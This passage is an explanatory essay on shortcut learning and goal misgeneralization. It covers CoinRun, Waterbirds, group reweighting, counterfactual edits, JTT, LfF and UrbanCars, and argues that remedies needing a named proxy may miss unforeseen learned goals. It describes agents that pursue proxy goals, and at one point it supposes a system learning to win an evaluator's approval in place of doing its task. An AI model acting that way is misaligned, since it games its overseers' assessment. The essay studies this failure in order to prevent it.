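# Why shortcut remedies that require naming the proxy in advance may not prevent unforeseen learned goals

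## How reweighting and counterfactual examples remove a known proxy

A set of training examples nearly always fits more than one rule. A classifier trained to pick out photographs of cows can learn the shape of a cow or the green grass around it, and the two rules score about the same as long as almost every cow in the collection stands in a field. Engineers who notice that a model has learned the grass have two standard remedies. Reweighting makes uncommon pictures, such as a cow on a beach, count for more during training. Counterfactual augmentation adds edited examples that differ from existing ones in one chosen respect. Both change the training data until the misleading feature no longer predicts the correct answer, and engineers usually apply them after someone has noticed that feature. Whether they also protect against unnoticed features matters most for systems that act, because such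 a system can learn a wrong goal in much the same way.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard small example, using a simple platform video game called CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

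In this case, the intended goal was to get the coin. Getting to the right-hand end was a *proxy*, a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training but can diverge from it later. A level with the coin in the middle is a *distinguishing situation* because the two goals lead to different behaviour there, and the training levels contained none. The outcome was *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that gets stuck behind a crate is merely incompetent, but a capable agent can do a good deal of harm while pursuing the wrong goal.

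*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the term beyond game-playing agents to any learning system, including image classifiers. In a classifier, the proxy is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, that predicts the label in training but not reliably after deployment, such as the grass in photos of cows. The *core feature*, such as the cow's shape, is the one the designer wants the model to use, and it still predicts the label when conditions change.

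In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this as preventing the failure, which is slightly stronger than the original claim of a great improvement. In a replication, Shah and colleagues let the coin land anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were.

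The 2% figure doesn't hold in general. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games in which ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the total in two cases and about 1% in the third. Some threshold exists because an agent that goes wrong in one level out of a hundred loses at most a hundredth of the available reward, and training can easily stop before gaining that last hundredth.

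Moving the coin also meant the designers did not have to work out exactly which proxy the agent had learned. Running right and running to the wall coincide in every training level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just short of the wall. Placing the coin at random makes both proxies unreliable, but the designers still had to know that the coin's position had never varied.

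### Reweighting a thousand birds

This example uses 1,000 photographs, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, in which the background (water or land) matches the kind of bird 95% of the time. It is a simplified version of Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label (here, the kind of bird) and a value of the named feature (the background), so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups.

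Reweighting weights each picture by the inverse of its group's share of the data, $w_g = n/n_g$, where $n$ is the total number of pictures and $n_g$ is the number in group $g$.

| Group | Pictures | Weight per picture | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 1,000/475 ≈ 2.1 | 1,000 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 1,000/25 = 40 | 1,000 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 1,000/25 = 40 | 1,000 |
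| Landbirds on land | 475 | 1,000/475 ≈ 2.1 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 pictures with water behind the bird, 475 show a waterbird, so without weights water is strong evidence of a waterbird. With the weights, the waterbirds and landbirds in these pictures have 1,000 units of weight each, so the chance of a waterbird given water is one half, the same as the chance when the background is unknown. The same holds for land, so the background carries no information about the label. A model that uses only the background was right on 95% of the unweighted data but is now right on half of the total weight, no better than guessing, while a model that recognises the bird loses no accuracy.

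Reweighting is possible here because fifty of the thousand pictures show waterbirds on land. If none did, there would be nothing to weight. The original CoinRun levels had no such exceptions, so the researchers had to generate new levels.

Fixed weights are one way to use the groups. Sagawa and colleagues study another, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the model to make its largest group loss as small as possible:

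$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss, which penalizes wrong or unsure answers. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so the emphasis shifts during training.

Researchers usually measure success by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the real Waterbirds data, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training reached 63.7% worst-group accuracy, reweighting 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. Reweighting can also do worse than ordinary training. In a language task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words like "never" are the shortcut, ordinary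 training scored 66.4%, reweighting 64.8% and group DRO 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think the fixed weights overemphasised the rare group in this task, at the expense of the others.

Both methods also require limiting memorisation. A large network can fit every training picture, including the rare ones, and once the loss is near zero in every group, reweighting the groups has little effect. In a hair-colour task with gender as the shortcut, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%. Even when the designer names the proxy correctly, removing it can therefore depend on training settings such as this penalty.

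### Two kinds of edit

If the rare examples don't exist, a designer can make them. *Counterfactual augmentation* means adding edited examples in which one factor changes and the others stay the same. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) grounds the idea in causality, treating a feature as spurious if changing it would leave the label correct. For example, the background of a gull photo is spurious because the label "gull" is still correct when the gull is in a car park. This test suggests two different kinds of edit.

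A counterfactual example changes a suspected proxy and keeps the label. If each of the 1,000 birds gets a second picture with the other background, waterbirds on water have 475 originals and 25 copies, while waterbirds on land have 25 originals and 475 copies. The landbirds balance in the same way, so every group has 500 pictures and no weights are needed. Lu and colleagues did the equivalent for text in 2018 by swapping gendered words, so that a sentence about a doctor who ran because "he" was late gets a copy with "she". Someone has to write the list of words to swap. Kaushik and colleagues note that the first version left personal names unchanged and that later researchers added pairs of names to the list.

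The other edit changes the core feature and flips the label. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, a classifier can learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. After editing, the same horror film appears once with a bad review and once with a good one, so the word no longer helps predict the label.

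A network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised ones, not far above chance. Training on both raised these scores to 81.7% and 92.0%. In the sentence-comparison task, a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 69% of the time, which was possible only through shortcuts. When it was trained on the combined original and revised data, its accuracy fell to about chance.

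*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) formalizes the label-flipping edit. Each example is a vector $x$ of core and spurious features. The edit adds a vector $z$ that changes the label, so $(x, +1)$ is paired with $(x+z, -1)$. In the ideal case, the spurious part of $z$ is zero, so every spurious feature has the same value in both examples, including any the editor never thought of.

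Real edits fall short of that in two ways. An editor may change only a few of the several core features that mark a label. According to the 2021 paper, this is likely to be common when workers rely on simple patterns. The unchanged core features then appear under both labels, and training on such pairs pushes the model to discount them as if they were shortcuts. An edit can also change a spurious feature along with the core one, and that spurious feature still predicts the label.

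The film reviews show hints of both problems. When two workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter. A network trained only on revised reviews scored 89.1% on revised reviews but 62.5% on originals, which suggests that the edits had regularities of their own.

### A proxy that nobody listed

Suppose that some of the 1,000 bird pictures carry a faint watermark from the archive that supplied them. The watermark appears on 450 of the 500 waterbirds and 50 of the 500 landbirds, so it agrees with the label 90% of the time. Suppose also that, within each kind of bird, the watermark is independent of the background. The background is a *named proxy* because the designer has specified it to the remedy, here through group labels, though an editing operation or a chosen test set would also work. The watermark is an *unnamed proxy* because the designer has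 not specified it, even if someone could have described it when asked.

The weights depend only on bird and background, so every picture in a group gets the same weight. The watermark agrees with the label for 90% of the pictures in each of the four groups, and equal weights within a group don't change that share. Each group has a total weight of 1,000, and pictures whose watermark agrees with the label make up 900 of it, or 3,600 out of 4,000 across all four groups. Reweighting therefore lowers the background's agreement with the label from 95% to 50% but leaves the watermark's at 90%.

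Group DRO does not help here either, because a classifier that reads only the watermark is right 90% of the time in every group. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 90%, within a point or two of the best figure that Sagawa and colleagues report for the real Waterbirds. Nothing suggests that their data contain such a watermark, but nobody could tell from the accuracy figure alone whether a model recognises birds or archive watermarks.

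Reweighting by background can also remove a proxy that no one named, if that proxy is independent of the type of bird once the background is known. Suppose boats appear in some of the water pictures, equally often behind either kind of bird. Boats then predict waterbirds only because water does, so reweighting by background removes the correlation between boats and waterbirds. The *coverage* of the weights or edits is the set of proxies they break, which can include proxies the designer didn't list.

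Swapping backgrounds leaves the watermark agreeing with the label in 90% of images, because each copy keeps its mark. An ideal label-flipping edit removes this correlation. If the edit replaces a gull with a sparrow and changes nothing else, a mark that agreed with the label now disagrees. The 1,000 originals then contribute 900 agreements and their 1,000 edited partners contribute 100, so the mark agrees with the label in 50% of the 2,000 images. But if the editing software happens to wipe the corner where the mark sits, agreement is 70%, and an editor who has never noticed the mark has no reason to check.

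In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by location. But the moons were also smaller, so counting white pixels would have worked as well. Placing the shapes at random positions in the training images would make the location rule fail, but counting pixels would still work unless someone also thought to vary the shapes' sizes.

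### The argument in four premises

From here the general argument is short.

1. Each remedy corrects only for what its designer specified.
2. Correcting for that leaves reliance on other proxies in place.
3. A capable system's goal may rest on a feature that nobody specified.
4. Nothing else in development reliably supplies the missing specification in time.

Therefore, these remedies may not prevent a system from learning a goal that nobody foresaw.

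Premise 1 needs a fairly loose reading of "specified". In the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the true shortcut, gender, with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender. A rough description of the proxy can therefore be enough, though someone still has to suspect something close to it. With label-flipping edits, the designer specifies the core feature instead of the proxy, and the difficulty is in making an edit that changes whether the goal is met but leaves everything else the same. This is easy when the goal is a coin, but when the goal is for an assistant to be useful to its owner, it is hard to say what the minimal edit would be.

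Premise 2 holds for the watermark but not for the ideal label-flipping edit. Real cases can be less clear-cut. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. People had identified gender as the problem, but removing applicants' names did not fix it, because the model could still infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

CoinRun is not evidence for premise 3, because the researchers deliberately fixed the coin in place and knew what the agent might learn instead. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their own demonstrations too. They worry more generally that every training run holds many features of the world fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic or major war, and that developers would have to anticipate before deployment which of these matter. Langosco and colleagues add that if complex tasks are full of proxies, it may be very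 hard to predict what a trained system will pursue. This concern is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated.

Most replies target premise 4. Developers might search for failures automatically, train against an adversary that searches for bad cases, or repair failures as they appear. Simply collecting more data seems the weakest option, since Geirhos and colleagues find that shortcut opportunities remain even when data sets grow by orders of magnitude.

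The word "may" belongs in the conclusion because of premise 3. Such remedies can help, since 2% of levels were enough to change what an agent runs towards. With the known proxy gone, the core feature may even be the easiest thing left to learn, in which case no unforeseen goal appears. The argument is only that removing the known proxy is not, by itself, a good reason to expect this.

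## What each method has to be told

According to premise 1, each remedy corrects only for what its designer specified. A designer can specify a proxy by labelling it on every training picture, or by relying on little more than a belief about how networks learn. Labels cost money, so researchers have looked hard for methods that need fewer of them. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call it a strong assumption that group labels are available during training. Premise 1 would be false if some method worked without the designer specifying anything about the proxy.

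The main candidates are group DRO, deep feature reweighting (DFR), Just Train Twice (JTT), targeted augmentation, Learning from Failure (LfF) and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL). The table lists them by how much prior knowledge they need, from most to least. The validation set in the third row is a set of examples kept out of training, which researchers use to choose settings such as how long to train.

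| What the designer provides | Method | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A label for the proxy on every training example | Group DRO | Label the background of every picture |
| Labels on a small set | DFR | Build a small set with equal numbers from each group |
| Labels on the validation set only | JTT | Label backgrounds there and keep the settings that do best on the worst group |
| The type of proxy, without labels | Targeted augmentation | Diagnose the type, then make examples that break it |
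| An assumption about how networks learn proxies | LfF, EIIL | Trust that the proxy will show up in an ordinary or deliberately biased model |

### Fewer labels, same name

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced DFR after finding that ordinary training learns features of both the object and the background. The last layer of a network sets how much each feature counts towards each class. DFR trains the whole network on all the data, then keeps the features and fits a new last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. The background predicts nothing in that set, so giving it weight does not improve the new layer's predictions.

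*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the small set as "unaffected by spurious features", but this is true only of the features someone used to balance it. In the watermark example, the mark would still match the label in 90% of a group-balanced set, so the new last layer could rely on it as much as the old one did.

Very few labels can be enough once somebody knows which proxy to label. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, train a network to recognise the background from a few labelled pictures, use its guesses as labels for all the others, and then run group DRO. In one test on Waterbirds, the background recogniser learned from 58 labelled pictures, only six of them from the worst group. The final classifier reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.2% for group DRO with every label. Nam,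 Kim and colleagues expressly set aside the problem of identifying the proxy in the first place, which is the problem premise 1 concerns.

Targeted augmentation doesn't require labelling the proxy in each example, but someone still has to identify the proxy first. In one well-known case, researchers found that image classifiers relied on texture more than shape, and they built an altered training set to push classifiers towards shape. No one had to label the texture of each picture, but *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) points out that discovering the reliance on texture took careful experiments with specially made images.

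### Letting a first model find the exceptions

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use no group labels during training. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and collect every training example it gets wrong. They then train a new model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated many times. A model stopped early tends to have learned the easy rule and little else, so its mistakes should include most of the exceptions to that rule.

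In the set of 1,000 bird pictures, a first model that uses only the background gets 50 wrong: the 25 waterbirds on land and the 25 landbirds on water. Including each of these pictures 19 times brings both rare groups up to 475, the size of each common group. The background then no longer predicts the type of bird, and nobody had to label the backgrounds.

A real first model makes mistakes in several groups. Waterbirds on land made up about 1.2% of the training pictures but 19.1% of the mistakes, and the model got 87.5% of the pictures in that group wrong. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented among the mistakes, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Dropping them from the repeated examples cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each mistake with a random picture from the same group made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from the mix of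 groups. Across four image and text tasks, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

JTT could also remove a proxy that nobody suspected. If the first model had relied on the watermark, its mistakes would be the 100 pictures where the watermark disagrees with the bird, and repeating these nine times would make the watermark useless for predicting the label. This counts against premise 1 as stated. But the background agrees with the label more often than the watermark does (95% against 90%), so a first model that weighted the two cues by how well they predict the label would follow the background whenever they conflicted. Its mistakes would be the same 50 pictures as before. The watermark also agrees with the label in about 90% of those pictures, so repeating them would leave it just as predictive.

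LfF makes a similar assumption, which Nam, Cha and colleagues tested. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in nearly every training image. A network trained to name the digit then scored 50.3% on images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, the network scored 99.97%. The correlation did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the intended feature. In that case, the loss on images that followed the correlation quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell later.

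LfF uses this difference in timing by training two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so examples that the network already finds easy have more influence, and its early habits grow stronger. The second network learns with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

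$$W(x)=\frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x)+L_D(x)}$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss of the biased network on that example and $L_D$ is the loss of the second network. Suppose a matching image has losses of 0.1 and 0.9. Its weight is 0.1. An exception with losses of 2.7 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9, so the second network learns mostly from what the biased network finds hard.

When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. LfF does not require anyone to identify colour as the problem, but Nam, Cha and colleagues describe it as using a form of human knowledge that is easier to obtain, namely that harmful proxies are easy to learn and are learned first. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and it is less clear that this would hold for an agent's goals. Running to the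 wall and running to the coin take the same skills, so an agent might learn both at the same rate. A goal such as winning an evaluator's approval might even take more skill than the task itself, and so appear late.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from an ordinary model, which they call the reference model. Their method, EIIL, freezes this model and sorts the training examples into two sets, called environments. A good feature should mean the same thing in both environments:

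$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every } h$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features that a model extracts from example $x$, $h$ for a particular value of them, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two environments. EIIL searches for the split that most violates this equation for the reference model. It then trains a new model from scratch on the two environments, using group DRO or a method that penalizes violations of the equation.

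If the reference model uses only the background, the worst split of the 1,000 bird pictures puts the 950 matching pictures in one environment and the 50 exceptions in the other. Water backgrounds then appear with waterbirds in the first environment and landbirds in the second, so a model that satisfies the equation cannot use the background. Creager and colleagues prove that such a split is the worst possible for a reference model that relies only on the spurious feature, but they add that the result requires knowing either that feature or a model that extracts it.

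With coloured digits, ordinary training happened to produce a suitable reference model. On Waterbirds, the reference model used a mixture of bird and background, and EIIL still helped, though without the guarantee. If the reference model relied on the bird's shape and a few pictures had the wrong label, EIIL could split the data by whether shape matched the label, and the new model would learn not to rely on shape, the feature it should use.

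JTT, LfF and EIIL are also limited as remedies for learned goals, because they all work by finding training examples in which the proxy fails. The original CoinRun levels contained no such examples, so these methods would not have helped.

### How the name comes back in

JTT requires choosing how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the training examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with labelled backgrounds. They also tried choosing by average accuracy, which requires no group labels.

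| Method and task | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen by average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| JTT, hair colour | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| LfF, Waterbirds | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| LfF, hair colour | 24.4% | 77.2% |

Ordinary training, with settings chosen using group labels, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on hair colour. Switching to JTT raised these scores by about 14 and 34 points, while choosing JTT's settings with group labels rather than without them made a difference of about 24 and 40 points. These figures are from 2021, and later methods may lose less without group labels. JTT also needed few labels, doing as well with 119 labelled validation pictures as with the full set, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number.

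Choosing settings this way also influences which proxy the method removes. Suppose one run of JTT stopped the model from relying on the watermark but not on the background. It would score badly on the background groups, and the researchers would discard it for a run that did the reverse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups, and that this may be hard in real applications.

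The method in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) uses no group labels, even at this stage. A pretrained vision-language model captions each training image, and the nouns and adjectives in the captions serve as a list of possible proxies. For each class and each word, the method compares the classifier's accuracy on images with and without that attribute. A large difference suggests that the classifier relies on that attribute. The method then clusters the images by these differences and retrains the classifier to tell the clusters apart, drawing equally from each. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on five data sets.

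This method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular proxy, but its list can contain only what the captions mention. A caption may well mention a pond but can easily leave out a faint mark in the corner.

The method in *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) starts with a list of attributes and estimates how much changing each one would change the correct label. It then trains the classifier to respond to each attribute by about that amount, so an attribute with no estimated effect should have no influence. The designer has to list the attributes and have some way of changing each one in an example, but doesn't have to say which are spurious.

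Premise 1 is therefore too strong if "specified" means "named". A designer can remove a proxy without naming it by correctly predicting how it will appear, for example as a habit the model learns early and that has some exceptions in the data, or as a word in a caption. The premise still holds for a proxy that fits no such prediction.

### Specifying the goal instead

Label-flipping edits are the best objection to premise 1, because the designer specifies the core feature instead of the proxy. Joshi and He analyze the effect of these edits in a simple linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

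The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core features $x_r$ have mean $y\mu_r$ and the spurious features $x_s$ have mean $y\mu_s$, both with random noise of variance 1. The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1. A linear predictor fitted by least squares to unlimited original data has the weights

$$\hat w=\left[\tfrac13\mu_r,\ \tfrac13\mu_s\right]$$

The learned predictor relies equally on the invariant and spurious features because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The designer wants a predictor that ignores the spurious features, which has the weights $w_{\text{inv}}=[\tfrac12\mu_r,\,0]$.

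A complete edit flips the label and moves the core features by $-2y\mu_r$, to the typical position for the other label. The spurious features stay unchanged, so they no longer correlate with the label, and their correlation with the core features also cancels. Least squares then gives exactly $w_{\text{inv}}$. The editor named no spurious feature, so if premise 1 requires naming a proxy, it fails in this model.

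The result depends on editing every core feature. Suppose the core features have two parts, with means $y\mu_{r1}$ and $y\mu_{r2}$, and the editor changes only the first. Let $a=\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ be the edited share of the core signal, between 0 and 1. The predictor's weights are then $\mu_{r1}/(1+a)$ on the edited part and zero on everything else, so the second part gets no weight, just as a shortcut would.

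Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the output of $w_{\text{inv}}$, under test conditions where the spurious features are pure noise. The predictor trained on unedited data has an error of $\tfrac16$. For incomplete edits, expanding the square gives

$$\frac12+\frac{a}{1+a}-\frac{2a}{1+a}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The first two terms are the average squares of the two predictions, and the third is twice the average of their product. This error is greater than $\tfrac16$ when $a<\tfrac12$, so editing less than half of the core signal is worse than not editing it. The paper gives a threshold of about 0.767 because its proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, which turns the last term into $a$. Correcting this lowers the threshold but doesn't affect the main point.

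The threshold also depends on how badly the shortcut fails after deployment. If the spurious features pointed to the wrong label, the error of the predictor trained on unedited data would rise to $\tfrac{7}{18}$. Incomplete edits would then be better as long as they covered more than an eighth of the core signal.

Joshi and He found a similar pattern in the sentence-comparison task. They sorted crowd workers' edits by type, such as inserting words or replacing single words. They then trained a language model on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on single-word replacements, where a model trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 75.2%. If every edit turns "eating" into "drinking", for instance, training does little to make the model respond when "two children"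 becomes "three children".

Training on edited data did not always do harm. Training on replacements of short phrases gave 77.1% on single-word replacements, slightly better than training on unedited data, perhaps because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes replacing single words. In a larger experiment with 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edited, training on insertions gave 80.4% on single-word replacements, against 79.9% for unedited data. Narrow edits seem to do harm mainly when they make up much of a small data set.

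The edits also strengthened an old shortcut. Words such as "not" were even more common in contradictions after the editing. On test sentences that contained such a word but were not contradictions, a model trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, while one trained on the unedited data scored 63.3%.

The designer of label-flipping edits therefore has to specify every part of the intended feature. This is probably easier for a goal that depends on one condition a program can check and change, such as whether a proof is valid, than for a goal with many parts. Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant to write programs that work, are secure and are easy to maintain, but makes pairs of examples that differ only in whether the program works. Security and ease of maintenance would be the same in both examples of each pair, so they would look like shortcuts. If the assistant learns as the linear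 model does, training on these pairs could teach it to ignore security and ease of maintenance.

Omissions therefore affect the two approaches differently. A proxy left off the list usually stays about as predictive as it was, but if the edits leave out part of the goal, training can push the system away from that part.

### What a long list costs

Reweighting quickly runs short of examples if a cautious designer tries to list every proxy anyone can think of. Suppose $k$ named cues each agree with the label 95% of the time and are independent once the label is known. The share of examples in which all of them disagree with the label is $0.05^k$. In a million examples, that is 50,000 for one cue, 2,500 for two, 125 for three and about 6 for four.

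Four binary cues and two labels make 32 groups. Inverse-frequency weights would make a picture in the smallest group count about 130,000 times as much as one in the largest, so one wrong label could do a lot of damage. Worst-group accuracy would also be almost meaningless, since it could depend on about three pictures.

Reweighting can be easier than the count suggests. In about 13,500 of the million examples, exactly two of the four cues disagree with the label. Here the cues carry no information about the label, even in combination, so training only on these examples would remove all four correlations with the label. But this discards almost 99% of the data and doesn't help measure performance on the rarest groups.

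Even a short list of proxies can cause problems in practice. In one standard task, a model has to detect toxic online comments, and the possible shortcuts are mentions of eight demographic identities. Pairing each identity with toxic or non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues merged the eight proxies into one and trained the method on four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the identities.

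Editing examples to change a proxy while keeping the label avoids the shortage, because a program can copy each example and set every listed proxy at random in the copy. One copy per example is enough for any number of proxies, but someone has to write a reliable edit for each one.

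## What happens to the remaining proxies when one is removed

According to premise 2, correcting for one proxy leaves the classifier relying on the others. The watermark example showed this for the training data. But a classifier combines all its cues in each decision, so removing one can also change what happens when another is misleading.

Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut, so tests on it could not reveal such an effect. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) objected that most work on shortcuts assumed there was only one, and they built a data set, UrbanCars, with two. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of training pictures,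 and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues are independent within each type of car, so both mislead in only 0.25% of pictures, or about 20 in a training set of 8,000.

The background gap is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the average on the training mix of pictures to pictures where only the background misleads. The object gap is the same measure for pictures where only the object misleads. Li and colleagues trained models using group DRO with labels for one cue or for both. Ordinary training used the labels only to decide when to stop.

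| Labels available | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | Ordinary training | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With only background labels, group DRO cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the object gap rose from 11.3 to 26.9. With only object labels, the object gap fell and the background gap rose. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole. They also tested three other methods that use labels, including DFR, and the gap for the unlabelled cue grew every time, by between 2.3 and almost 45 points.

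The last column covers the hardest pictures, where both cues misled. All four methods did better on these than ordinary training, even with labels for only one cue, although they did worse on one other kind of picture.

With labels for both cues, group DRO reduced all three gaps, though partly because average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. On pictures where only the background was misleading, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%. Li and colleagues propose a method that does better when the designer knows about both cues. It trains three separate last layers, one on pictures with swapped backgrounds, one on pictures with swapped objects, and one on unedited pictures. A further layer estimates which kind of picture the input is and weights the three outputs accordingly. This left gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. The method needs no labels on individual pictures,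 but someone has to know how many shortcuts there are and what type each one is.

### One pass or two

JTT does not use group labels in training, so it might seem able to handle both cues at once. In UrbanCars, the result depended on how long the first model trained:

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
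| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

The two cues are equally predictive, but the network learned the background sooner. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary model's answers with each cue on balanced pictures, where chance is a 50% match. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. It therefore made most of its mistakes on pictures with a misleading background, so repeating those pictures weakened the background cue but had little effect on the object cue.

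After two passes, the first model's answers matched each cue about 71% of the time. More of its mistakes now involved a misleading object, and JTT weakened the object cue instead. The shift in mistakes explains the direction of this change better than its size. With a first model that followed the two cues about equally, JTT might have reduced both gaps, but it halved the object gap and increased the background gap by half. EIIL, which also starts from an early model, showed the same reversal.

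In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt UrbanCars and found the same pattern for JTT after one pass. The background gap fell from 8.3 to 1.2 points, while the object gap rose from 10.1 to 16.4. By choosing the number of passes, a designer can therefore unknowingly choose which proxy to remove.

Networks that process text also pick up several shortcuts at different rates. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models on multiple-choice reading questions that either of two shortcuts could solve. Early in training, the models favoured the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. Later they relied more on a single word that was unusually common in correct options. In a related task with three shortcuts, the models learned a mixture. These experiments did not test what happens to the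 other shortcuts when one is removed, but they suggest that having several proxies at once is not limited to artificially composed pictures.

### One cue with labels and one without

In UrbanCars, the researchers knew about both cues and withheld one set of labels. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) set up a similar test in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* and added a method that needs no group labels. The top half of each image shows a vehicle or an animal, which the model has to identify. The bottom half shows a digit or an item of clothing, coloured red or green. The known cue is the style of the bottom half (digit or clothing), which agrees with the label 75% of the time. The unknown cue is its colour, which agrees 85%, 90% or 95% of the time.

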